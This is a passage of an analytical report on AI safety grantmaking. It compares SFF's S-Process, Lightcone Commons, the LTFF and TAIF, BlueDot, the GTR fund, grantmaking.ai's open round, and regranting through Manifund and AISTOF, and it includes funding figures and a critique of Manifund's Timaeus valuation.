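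Many of the complaints were about time and software. SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the author said the compulsory parts alone took much longer. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring each from 0 to 4, which allows about 20 seconds per application. The applications were so long that the author thought they had not read any in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries.

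If that experience was typical, SFF's long form wastes effort on both sides, and a founder may spend days on answers that an evaluator never reads. SFF's organizers replied that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort applications, and that these would compete with serious ones for attention. That concern is reasonable when proposals rise from about 120 to about 200 in a year, but addressing it doesn't require a form so long that evaluators skip most of it. The organizers said they were working on improvements. One commenter who was used to applying to the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, found SFF's form much easier.

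A more serious complaint was that some recommenders' curves did not reflect their beliefs. The author described an experienced recommender whose curves assigned zero value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million, and who changed some of the curves after the author objected. A recommender replied that they might be the person described and that the choice had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the post.

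This complaint is fundamental because the software can only find the best grants according to the curves, and people rarely think about charities in curves. Someone who would give sensible answers to "How much should this group get?" can easily draw a curve that falls too early. Discussion corrected one such mistake, but the author thought most of the others were more subtle.

The author also argued that the S-Process lacks some advantages of full-time grantmaking. Nobody follows an applicant from one year to the next, and most recommenders are new to the job. They often don't know what professional grantmakers know about an organization, and they pay too little attention to how long its money will last. SFF cannot easily negotiate in private, coordinate with other funders, or steer a grantee towards a better plan.

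Of those weaknesses, the lack of continuity matters little to a first-time applicant, who has no history for a recommender to remember. But a founder with three months of runway is in trouble if the recommenders don't notice how little time is left, and one whose plan needs reshaping won't get the kind of help that Coefficient's grant investigators offer.

SFF's organizers corrected some of the post, saying that recommenders did divide up the work and that people, not AI, had chosen the short names the author found confusing. They checked the author's report that the software had deleted changes, and found one note that had reverted to an older version and three that had lost text. They also said they interview users but would like to do more of it.

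The post was harsh, but its overall verdict was milder than its title. The author called SFF "substantially net-positive" and guessed, based on earlier rounds and on how the process works, that the grants SFF had not yet made would produce more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. The post is better evidence about what it's like to be a recommender than about the quality of the grants.

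Another dispute was about who could stop a grant. The author complained about confusing new eligibility rules, some meant to keep SFF from funding too many advocacy projects. The recommender who endorsed the post said SFF had suggested they wait to write about their greatest concern until SFF settled on a final policy in September.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF, says it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to arrange. It can refuse to arrange a proposed grant, most likely when it thinks the risk of harm outweighs the benefits. In 2026 it asked a panel of outside organizations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Each organization could give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain.

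SFC initially told grant reviewers that the panel would vote and could veto grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's statement *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), last updated on September 9, this was wrong because the panel only advises and SFC makes the decision. The statement attributes the error to confusion inside SFC, for which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility.

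Recommenders have reason to care about the difference, because a veto would let the panel block a project that one enthusiast could otherwise fund. SFC's own right to object has a similar effect, but SFC has a legitimate reason not to arrange a grant that it expects to do harm.

The choice of panel members is harder to defend. Four have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. In 2025, SFF recommended grants of between $289,000 and $919,000 to three of these. Five more members are anonymous. SFC wants advice from organizations that work in the same area as the proposed grant, but these can also compete with the applicant for money and staff.

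SFC typically tells recommenders how many opinions were positive and how many negative, but it shows individual answers only to its staff and the funders. This lets panel members speak freely, but a founder may never learn that a rival advised against the grant, or get a chance to reply. SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more chaos.

### Lightcone Commons: a simpler version for more donors

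Habryka, who had helped build SFF's software, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to offer the same basic method to more donors. It is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Donors can bring their own evaluators, and can join or leave at any time before they commit their money at the end of a round.

Lightcone Commons evaluators have to do less than SFF's. They rank projects in the order they would fund them and indicate when more money for one project would be less useful than starting to fund the next. They don't have to read every application, attend meetings or work in special tracks. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant to get full consideration. Habryka expects evaluators to stay for several rounds and update their rankings, which should provide more continuity than SFF has.

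Donors can also rank projects themselves, or they can rank evaluators and let the evaluators choose projects. Habryka estimates that choosing projects takes a donor about 50 hours, while deciding which evaluators to trust takes about 10. A donor who brings an evaluator they already know might need only two or three hours.

When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the amount each is giving away in the round. Each donor stops contributing once the project has received as much as that donor wants it to get. Suppose donor A is giving away $600,000 and wants project X to get up to $100,000, while donor B is giving away $300,000 and wants X to get up to $150,000.

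Both want to pay for the first $100,000. A's budget is twice B's, so A pays two-thirds of it, about $66,700, and B pays about $33,300. Only B wants to pay for the next $50,000, so B covers all of it. X gets its $150,000, with about $66,700 from A and $83,300 from B.

| | Funder A | Funder B | Project X receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for the round | $600,000 | $300,000 | |
| First $100,000 | $66,700 | $33,300 | $100,000 |
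| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,700 | $83,300 | $150,000 |

Evaluators who like the same project split its cost in the same way, using the budgets donors have given them to direct. An evaluator's budget therefore helps fund more projects than they might expect, so they need to rank more projects than it could cover alone.

The rule addresses donors' incentive to wait for each other. Unlike investors, who want to be early because the first investors get the most shares for their money, donors often want to be last. If another donor pays for a project they both like, a donor can spend the money on something else. If everybody waits, a new organization can run out of money even though several donors agree that it deserves support.

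Splitting the cost makes it less expensive to go first, but donors are still tempted to wait. In the example, if A leaves X off the list and B is willing to pay the whole $150,000, X gets the same amount and A has $66,700 to spend elsewhere. The platform makes this riskier by letting everyone respond when a donor changes their ranking or budget, and every donor must approve their final list before the round ends. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* says the rule isn't perfect but is "good enough". That seems a fair judgement for a small group of donors who expect to meet again in the next round.

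Lightcone Commons has no vetoes, so a donor or evaluator can argue against a project but can't stop someone else from funding it. Habryka reserves the right not to send a grant through Lightcone's own charity or company, and the law may forbid some payments, but a donor can still pay the grantee directly. This design protects unpopular projects better than SFF's current rules do, but it protects less against a donor who funds something harmful.

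Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. Donors who give large amounts get a discount. An evaluator who directs $3 million would earn $60,000. The work takes at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 hours each round, though Habryka expects many evaluators to do much more.

Paying evaluators should attract better ones and give them a reason to spend more time on the work. It also rewards them for attracting donors, which they can do without being right. An evaluator who writes persuasively might earn a lot, while one who carefully concludes that most applicants deserve nothing won't earn more for saying so. Donors can limit this problem by checking how earlier recommendations turned out, but new organizations take years to show results.

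Applying to Lightcone Commons is much easier than applying to SFF. Its application, *Apply for funding*, has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistical details. Founders can edit it after submitting. The platform has also imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and evaluators can recommend people who never applied.

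Unlike SFF, Lightcone Commons accepts individuals without a fiscal sponsor, and it sponsors them itself if their work counts as charitable. Founders in India or Russia are unlikely to benefit, because Habryka has found it nearly impossible to send grants there. An Indian researcher suggested paying for research as a service instead, and Habryka agreed to look into it.

By default, all the platform's donors and evaluators can see an application, and they may share it with outsiders to get advice. This can bring a founder to the attention of several donors at once, but it also means they may all see a bad first draft. Applicants with sensitive plans should leave out the details and ask evaluators to contact them.

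Lightcone's staff read each application first and give it ratings of one to five stars, along with a score from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. Applications stay in the round whatever their ratings, but evaluators can skip some, and busy evaluators will probably start with those that have the most stars. The staff may therefore have more influence over which founders get noticed than you would expect from the platform's neutral rules.

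### The first Lightcone round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The tentative list of donors at the launch totaled about $24 million. It included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave at least as much, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. The LTFF and the ARM Fund, another AI safety fund, planned to give about $2 million each.

Applications closed on August 23, and recommendations were due two months later. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on the round. The second round's results aren't due until January 2027, so Manifund's figure of $45 million for 2026 suggests that the first round was much larger than Habryka had predicted, unless Manifund also counted other grants or money for January.

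Donors who commit to a grant have two months to send the money, and Habryka will bar anyone who doesn't from future rounds. Applications are now always open, with a round every three months. Habryka hopes to switch to monthly rounds, perhaps in early 2027. If that works, founders will no longer have to plan their fundraising around a single annual deadline like that of SFF's Main Round.

The two funders share some donors and evaluators. Tallinn and Moskovitz give to both, and two of the evaluators Lightcone announced for its first round, Mowshowitz and Soares, were SFF recommenders in 2025. Some evaluators also lead organizations that need funding. Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure received a $1.3 million recommendation from SFF in 2025, and Soares's MIRI also did well, mostly through a track on which Soares did not sit. Because the funders overlap, a rejection from SFF is some evidence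 of how Lightcone Commons will respond, but Lightcone's other evaluators, such as Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, may see the project differently.

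## Small funds that anyone can apply to

SFF and Lightcone Commons accept applications from strangers, but their evaluators compare newcomers with groups they have known for years, and SFF's median grant in 2025 was $240,500. A founder who knows no grantmakers and needs $30,000 is more likely to get it from one of a few smaller funds, which exist mainly to make small grants to people without connections.

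Larger funders tend to avoid small grants because much of the work is the same whatever the amount. Somebody has to read the plan, check the applicant, settle the legal questions and send the money. If that takes 20 hours, a grantmaker hands out $1,250 an hour by making $25,000 grants and $125,000 an hour by making $2.5 million grants.

Small funds also accept that many of their grants will fail. EA Funds expects most of the grants from its new AI fund to achieve little or nothing, and a few big successes to make up for the rest. Grantmakers call this "hits-based giving". Suppose a fund makes 20 grants of $50,000 and 19 of them achieve nothing. The fund has still done well if the twentieth starts an organization that is worth more than $1 million to the field and would not otherwise have existed. But it is hard to know whether an organization would have existed without the grant, and for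 the first few years it is also hard to tell whether a fund with poor results has poor judgement or bad luck.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF was the best-known fund of this kind. Between 2017 and 2026 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

The fund's managers worked part-time. Their main jobs were running organizations, doing safety research or working on AI policy, and the fund relied on that experience to judge applications. A researcher can often tell quickly whether a proposal in their own subfield makes sense, while a full-time generalist would have to ask others. But applications have to wait when the managers are busy with their main jobs.

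The fund gave around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, according to Manifund, usually in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, worth a total of $1.2 million, while Coefficient roughly doubled its spending on AI safety. In 2026 it made 13 or 18 grants, depending on which EA Funds records you use. Its last written grant report covers the period up to March 2024.

The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026, roughly three times what it gave away in all of 2025, so it did not shrink for lack of money. Its applicants were probably limited more by the managers' time and willingness to make grants than by donors' money.

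Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons for closing it, including a legal one. EA Funds is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity. A grant from one charity to another is fairly simple, but a charity that pays an individual or a company has to make sure for itself that the money serves a charitable purpose, and the law limits charities' political activity. Parikh said that many of the grants the fund's team was most excited about went to individuals, companies or work close to policy and advocacy. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time and created disproportionate risk for CEA. Over time, Parikh began to limit the fund to grants that CEA could comfortably handle.

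Parikh thought this was a reasonable trade for CEA, but not one they wanted to keep making. It is a serious problem for this kind of fund, because a person with an idea and no legal entity is the sort of applicant it exists to serve. The new fund still accepts such applicants, and EA Funds says it is working on better procedures for them.

Parikh also pointed out that the LTFF had few competitors in 2017, while several other funders now make many small grants. The managers had other work they thought was more valuable, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Parikh doubted that a shortage of evaluators' hours was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. They were more worried about the field's ability to notice important ideas it is neglecting, and did not think full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop that ability.

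Parikh's view is nearly the opposite of Muehlhauser's, which is that the field badly needs more grantmakers. But Parikh was talking about billions of dollars, and they agreed that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff. The LTFF's experience over the last two years suggests the same.

The managers decided not to hand the fund's name to a new team because they thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and new managers would have inherited a reputation they had not earned. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round, where some of the same managers served as evaluators. About $0.9 million went to start TAIF.

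TAIF opened on August 11, 2026 (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time. It accepts applications at any time from individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with a new idea, and most of its grants will be below $150,000. Most of the $4 million that Manifund expects from the two funds in 2026 is probably old LTFF money, unless TAIF has raised a lot more since its launch.

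### BlueDot's grants and incubator

BlueDot taught courses before it made grants. The courses produced people who wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot concluded that there were too few organizations for them to join. Its first grants were very small, mostly a few hundred dollars for computing power. *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*, an early BlueDot post, reported 77 of these. By late November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,359 Rapid Grants worth $4.3 million, still only about $3,200 each.

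A Rapid Grant can pay for a quick test of an idea. Seed Grants are for founders and range from $20,000 to $200,000. BlueDot has made 19 Seed Grants, averaging about $79,000. Applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course, and BlueDot can sometimes fund companies. It cannot send money to about two dozen countries, including China, India and Russia.

BlueDot also tries to produce founders. In 2025 it invited seven people to its London office for what they thought was an advanced course. On the first day, the staff decided to turn it into an incubator, aiming to find at least one pair of cofounders. By the end of that day, BlueDot had concluded that none of the seven would start anything together. The staff thought the participants were talented and blamed their own selection process, which had not tested whether any of them would work well as a pair.

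BlueDot's Incubator Week produced a startup called Exona, which prices the risks of AI models. BlueDot gave it £50,000. Within about a month, Exona had raised more money and started hiring, according to BlueDot's *Announcing Incubator Week v2*.

BlueDot now asks people to bring a potential cofounder. Its *Incubator Week* page describes five days in San Francisco with all expenses paid. Each pair works out how an AI disaster might happen, calls experts, tests possible solutions and, if they want to continue, pitches for a grant. They can attend without having an idea beforehand or quitting their jobs. This seems a sensible response to the first attempt, since asking a friend to spend a week on a problem is much easier than asking them to start an organization.

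Past cohorts had 50 participants and have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. That is a lot for such a young program, but BlueDot does not say how the money was divided, so one or two teams may have raised most of it. BlueDot also chose people who seemed likely to found something, so some would presumably have raised money without the program.

### The GTR AI Safety Fund

The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin is potentially much larger than TAIF. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, launched it on September 14, 2026 with a commitment of €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Beckers and his sister Lisa Beckers, who manages the foundation behind the fund, had been making grants since 2023, including to Apollo Research.

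The fund says it backs people rather than fixed projects, at any career stage and in any country. Its interests include AI-enabled weapons, loss of control over AI, and the slower effects of AI on how people develop and behave. Applicants send a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, which is far less work than SFF's form. The fund also offers advice and introductions.

GTR has not published its grant sizes, so founders have to guess how much to ask for. It lists only four people, including an advisor and the two siblings. Its short form, large budget and lack of country restrictions will attract many applications, which four people may struggle to read carefully. Still, applicants benefit from having a fund whose money does not come from Moskovitz or Tallinn.

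### 581 applications for $1 million

In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that need money, opened with a one-off $1 million grant round that anyone could apply to. One donor, Anton Makiievskyi, funded the round. The database's developers wanted to help new donors find small projects outside the established funders' networks. The lead developer's announcement, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026), offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund handled the payments so that applicants did not need a legal entity.

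Manifund reports 581 applications. Of those, the organizers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 (5.7%) received money, an average of about $30,300 each. Other open calls have similar odds. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) covers a program run by Astral Codex Ten, a popular blog that funds many causes besides AI. The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and partners, mostly attracts established research institutions.

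| Open call | Applications | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
| Alignment Project, first round | more than 800 | 60 | under 7.5% |

A short application can still be worth the time despite these odds. Dividing $1 million by 581 applications gives about $1,700 per application, so someone who values their time at $50 an hour could spend 34 hours on the form before the time was worth more than the average payout. The odds vary by applicant, though. A strong candidate has a much better chance than 5.7%, and a project that doesn't fit the fund has almost none.

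A rejection is also weaker evidence against a project than founders might fear. Astral Codex Ten told its 612 unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas. It had turned some down because it could not investigate them deeply enough, had conflicts of interest, or did not have enough money. In the grantmaking.ai round, at least 58 applications that a reviewer endorsed got no funding. A founder with a good plan should expect to apply to several funds, and should not build a budget around any one of them.

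Applicants also have to decide how much to ask for. One person who was volunteering on AI safety alongside a full-time job told Brooks that $5,000 would be no use because they needed enough to quit. Brooks advised asking for the minimum that would make quitting possible, such as $30,000 for six months, and accepting that the answer might be no. This is also good advice for founders, since a grant that covers only part of a salary rarely gets an organization very far.

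Funders do most of their work on applications they will reject. Reading each of grantmaking.ai's 581 applications once, at 15 minutes each, would take one person about 145 hours, or more than four hours for every grant made. Its three reviewers also had other jobs. Obvious misfits are quick to remove, but they made up only a quarter of the total, which left more than 400 applications to compare.

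The organizers tried to spread the work by making most of each application public and inviting comments. They set aside $100,000 of the budget for the best commenters to grant to others. One reader warned that the first few comments or famous names might sway reviewers, and suggested collecting reviewers' views privately before any discussion. Brooks said the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for this round. Public comments probably help reviewers find information they would have missed, but they work best for applicants the commenters have heard of, who need an open fund least.

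Before the round, *We're building grantmaking.ai* had raised the possibility of distributing about $1 million a month if things went well. The organizers have not announced a second round. Funders often struggle to keep open calls running. European AI & Society Fund's *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* describes a program that planned to accept applications continuously, with three cut-off dates, but closed after the first because it had already allocated its entire budget. TAIF, which started with about $1 million, also wants to accept applications continuously.

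### Does the field need more small grants?

EA Funds' case for TAIF is that a lot of money will soon reach AI safety, and only organizations that can hire people and run projects will be able to use it. New organizations usually start with small checks, which few funders offer. EA Funds therefore argues that donors should pay for many small attempts to start organizations now, so that enough exist when the money arrives.

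The prediction about money is already partly true. Manifund's figures suggest that funders' giving will roughly triple in 2026. But the much larger sum that EA Funds describes, at least $37 billion a year across all causes, depends on people who became rich from AI giving their wealth away. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties the timing to two companies' stock market listings. A delay would hurt the newest organizations most. If a founder starts with enough money for nine months and the new donors arrive in two years, the organization will need other funding in between.

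Donors need organizations to fund, but these don't all have to be new. Coefficient has made very large renewal grants to established groups such as Redwood Research and Epoch AI, and large donors can keep doing this for some time. The stronger argument for new organizations is that existing ones don't work on some problems, and open applications can bring in ideas that no funder thought to ask for.

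The claim that organizations start small is the weakest part of the case. Resolution started with $160 million. Coefficient's smallest Tailwind grants are $200,000, and most grants in the Astralis Foundation call were to be at least $100,000. EA Funds says that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many organizations got their first check from the LTFF, but it does not say how many. Counting how many of the 820 grants led to an organization that still exists would provide far better evidence than EA Funds has offered so far.

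How much money a new organization starts with probably depends on its founder's reputation. A well-known researcher can start with millions, while somebody without a reputation has to start with whatever a small fund will risk. So the claim is true of the people TAIF wants to help, even if not of the field's largest new organizations.

Small grants were hard to get in 2025, when the LTFF made only 20. They are easier to get now that BlueDot has grown very quickly and GTR has opened. Parikh cited the number of other funders as a reason to close the LTFF. But BlueDot gives far more to individuals than to new organizations, so a founder who needs $50,000 to start one still has few funders to apply to.

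The main objection to TAIF's argument is that founders are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving tells founders that it considers talent the most important constraint on impact. A commenter on Brooks's announcement wrote that there seemed to be plenty of funding and "not enough great applicants". The results of that round do not fit this very well, because reviewers endorsed nearly three times as many applications as the money covered. But reviewers need much less confidence in an applicant to endorse a $30,000 project than to trust them to run an organization, and many applicants were probably not trying to start one.

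EA Funds agrees that good founders are hard to find, but argues that more people would leave a safe job to try if they could get early money quickly and reliably. That is plausible for someone who already has a plan and a cofounder, but money doesn't do much to create a founding team. BlueDot's first incubator offered seven capable people a week of help and the possibility of funding, and still did not produce a founding pair.

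TAIF's own grants will eventually provide some evidence. EA Funds has asked people to judge the fund by its quarterly reports and promised the first before the end of 2026. That report had not appeared by early December, but it is not late yet. EA Funds' public database listed no TAIF grants on November 1, but it also listed no third-quarter grants from any of EA Funds' other funds.

In the meantime, TAIF has to raise money without a track record. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, used to send money to the LTFF but will not transfer its approval to a new team (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*). It plans to evaluate TAIF in early 2027. Until then, donors can give to TAIF through Giving What We Can's website, but without its recommendation.

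## Regranting: individuals who give from a delegated budget

Regranting gives individuals a share of a donor's money and lets them decide whom to fund. These regrantors may already know the founder, whereas a small open fund has to judge strangers by their application forms. Most regrantors are researchers or run organizations of their own, and make grants on the side.

A regrantor decides alone, while a committee funds a project only if several people support it. The LTFF's managers, for example, scored proposals and funded those with a high enough average. The holder of a donor-advised fund also chooses grants alone, but is usually giving away their own money. Scouts can bring a founder to a funder's attention but can't promise money.

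Formally, a regrantor also only recommends grants, because a charity holds the money and has to approve each one. But the charity normally approves them unless it finds a legal problem, a worrying conflict of interest or a risk of harm.

### From the Future Fund to Manifund

The model came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 it invited 21 people to give away money on its behalf, typically with budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars and about six months to spend them. Large funders often don't know about the best opportunities, according to *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*, so the fund tended to choose people who had good ideas but no easy access to money. It paid them according to the amount and quality of their grants, and kept their names private.

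By April 2022 the fund had more than 100 regrantors. It had also recruited more than 50 "grant recommenders", who had no budgets, and had partly randomized who got which role. Comparing the two groups could have shown later funders whether having a budget matters. The fund planned a systematic review for the autumn, but FTX collapsed in November.

The best remaining evidence is Beckstead and colleagues' *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, which the fund's own staff wrote four months after the launch. Regrantors had made 168 grants and investments across many causes, worth about $31 million. Most of the money went to 11 grants of $500,000 or more, which totaled about $23 million, while the 110 grants below $50,000 totaled about $2 million.

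The staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of these projects. The program also took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the fund's open call. But Beckstead and colleagues added that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. This suggests regrantors helped more by finding projects than by seeing merit the staff would have missed. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

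Manifund adopted regranting in 2023. Its founder, Austin Chen, had wanted to test "impact markets", in which early donors to a successful project could sell their share of the credit to later donors. Chen recalls in *What happened to impact markets* (2026) that after the first small experiment there was nothing to do for six months except wait for the results. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested regranting and introduced a donor.

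That donor gave $1.5 million anonymously. Manifund started with 14 regrantors and budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. The donor nominated the regrantors with the largest budgets, and Manifund chose those with the smallest. Unlike the Future Fund, it did not pay its regrantors, and it published their names and all their grants. Spending was slow at first. By September 2023, Manifund had raised about $2.4 million since its founding and committed about $0.8 million of it (Manifund 2023).

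### How a Manifund regrant works

Founders can post a public proposal on Manifund's site, or a regrantor can approach someone who hasn't asked for money. A regrantor who funds a project publishes a short explanation of their reasons, any reservations, how they chose the amount, and any conflicts of interest. These explanations can be frank. For example, the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch gave $20,000 for training data meant to help AI models reason well about animal welfare, and wrote that it was unlikely to have very large effects at that scale.

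Manifund's staff then check that the project is genuine, legal and within the charity's mission, but they do not reassess whether it is a good idea. If it passes, they credit the money to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. Recipients can be individuals, companies or charities. The money can arrive within a week of the regrantor's recommendation.

In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million (about $154,000 each), roughly a third of the money that went through Manifund that year. The first ten that Manifund announced included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Manifund wanted people who could spend at least five hours a month on the work, and mostly avoided existing grantmakers, who already had ways to get projects funded. It encouraged grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to people larger funders had not noticed.

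Manifund set out two versions of the program for 2026. With $2 million, it could give 10 to 15 regrantors a starting budget of $100,000 each. With $5 million, it could give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 more. These starting budgets total $4 million, leaving $1 million, presumably to top up the regrantors who did best.

Manifund also began inviting people to fund their own regranting, with a minimum of $50,000, and hoped to attract employees of AI companies. These regrantors could use a donor-advised fund instead, but Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* points out that Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor for their grantees and handles the agreements and bank transfers. Manifund tried self-funded regranting with the researcher Leo Gao, who made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety.

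The Falcon Fund, which Manifund launched in April 2026, relies on a single regrantor, Abramovitch. It is an animal welfare fund with a particular interest in how advanced AI will affect animals, so few AI safety founders will qualify. Manifund's *Falcon Fund* promises grants of $25,000 to $150,000 in under a week and sets a target of raising $2 million by mid-May. At the end of September the fund was offering $500,000 and had given away $140,000 in five grants.

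SFF has a much larger regranting budget than Manifund. Its roughly 40 Speculation Grant makers have about $400,000 to $500,000 each, according to Manifund, and their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Lightcone Commons similarly lets invited "direct grantors" fund a project immediately. If evaluators award the project money in the next round, Lightcone Commons repays the grantor from that award, and the grantor can spend the money again.

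The organization that holds the money can limit regrantors' independence. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 SFF blocked all Speculation Grants to advocacy organizations, after about 25 groups had expected to get money that way. Habryka, who was designing a rival to SFF at the time, guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million in funding. A few of those groups may have been relying on the money to pay salaries.

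### AISTOF: one person with a pooled fund

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) works like a regrantor with a very large budget. Several donors pool their money, and JueYan Zhang decides how to spend it. Running the fund takes about one full-time employee's work. AISTOF has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants since September 2023. Manifund recommends it to founders who need an answer quickly.

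Outsiders know little about where most of this money goes. Manifund estimates that AISTOF has given away $47 million but can list grants for only 9% of that. More is known about the money AISTOF sends through Manifund, which was $1.75 million in 17 grants in 2025 and $2.77 million in 28 grants in the first ten months of 2026. The average in both periods was about $100,000 per grant, which is a useful guide for founders deciding how much to ask for.

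Zhang also makes investments and loans. AISTOF has invested $400,000 in Equistamp, which runs AI evaluations, and $350,000 in the accelerator Seldon, and has lent $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch. If an investment pays off or a borrower repays a loan, Manifund's general policy is to return the money to the regrantor's account, where it can fund something else.

AISTOF has no application form, but Manifund suggests that founders post a public proposal on its site, where Zhang may see it. If Zhang turns a founder down, nobody else at the fund can approve the grant.

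### Did one grant pay for the whole program?

Manifund's favorite example in its case for regranting is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In the summer of 2023, its founders requested money for a six-month project to find out whether this approach, "developmental interpretability", was worth pursuing. They had also applied to SFF and Lightspeed Grants but had no other funding.

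Four regrantors gave Timaeus $143,200. The main regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, in a research training program called MATS. SFF gave the group $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient gave it grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, which won its $160 million grant a month later.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, so its funding grew about 53-fold:

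0.20 × $160,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

Multiplying the $143,200 by 53 gives about $7.6 million. By this measure, one early grant was worth more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors have given away in total.

The calculation assumes that donors in each year "buy" the same fraction of the organization, so that raising 53 times as much money means the organization is worth 53 times as much. But when a startup sells new shares, the earlier investors' fraction shrinks. Suppose donors bought 20% each year. After the three later rounds, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first donors would have only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original fraction. Their stake would then be worth $3.9 million, less than the program cost.

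The 20% is also a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. Four of the seven founding team members Resolution announced came from Timaeus, which would justify a larger share. But the grant might never have happened without Geoffrey Irving, who came from AISI. Resolution may also never receive the grant's conditional $52 million.

| Version of the calculation | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|
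| Manifund's version | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | $19.1M |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | $3.8M |
| Only the $108M base grant counts | $5.2M |
| Each year's donors buy 20%, and earlier stakes shrink | $3.9M |

Other funders' contributions are a bigger problem. By the same arithmetic, SFF's $455,000 was worth about $24 million, more than SFF gave away in either of its two rounds that year. If the Timaeus grant is evidence for regranting, it is just as much evidence for the S-Process. But the regrantors gave first, so the case for regranting depends on what would have happened without them.

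In an earlier review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund staff member Richardson wrote that Timaeus would probably have got its later funding without the regrants. Richardson thought they brought Timaeus into existence several months sooner and made its finances more secure. Hoogland gives the regrants more credit, saying they let the team start months earlier and that public support from known researchers played a significant role in winning over SFF. Helping a successful group start several months sooner is a good return on $143,200, but it is worth much less than a quarter of all the money the group later raised.

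The size of a later grant is a poor measure of value. When investors sell a startup, the buyer pays them for what it has become, whereas Coefficient's $160 million is a budget for work that Resolution hasn't done yet. Its size also partly reflects how much computing the plan needs. By this measure, a group that talked one large funder into a bad idea would rank above a group that solved an important problem cheaply. Funders also have far more to give than they did in 2023, which makes almost any early grant to a surviving organization look better.

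Manifund compares its best result, chosen after the fact, with the cost of all its regrants, including the failures. That is the right comparison for a program that expects a few big successes, so choosing the winner afterwards matters less than it might seem. But Manifund also chose the measure afterwards, and has not applied it to other funders' whole portfolios.

### The case for many small budgets

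Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because people fund their best ideas first. A researcher with $100,000 can pick the two or three most promising people they know, while a professional with $30 million to spend has to go much further down their list of candidates.

This depends on how good the professional's last few grants are. Coefficient's staff say they leave good opportunities unfunded because they lack time, which suggests that their last $100,000 is still well spent. Regrantors could ease that shortage only slightly. If all 13 regrantors in 2025 had worked the five hours a month Manifund asks for, they would have worked 780 hours in total, less than half of one full-time job. Their advantage has to come mostly from what they already know from their own work.

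Rob Long is probably a better example of this than Timaeus. In October 2023 Long was an expert on whether AI systems might be conscious and had good contacts at AI companies, but he was unsure whether to ask one of them for a desk and access to its models. Joel Becker, a regrantor, found this "preposterous" and paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. Given his hesitation about asking for a desk, Long might well not have applied for a grant. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

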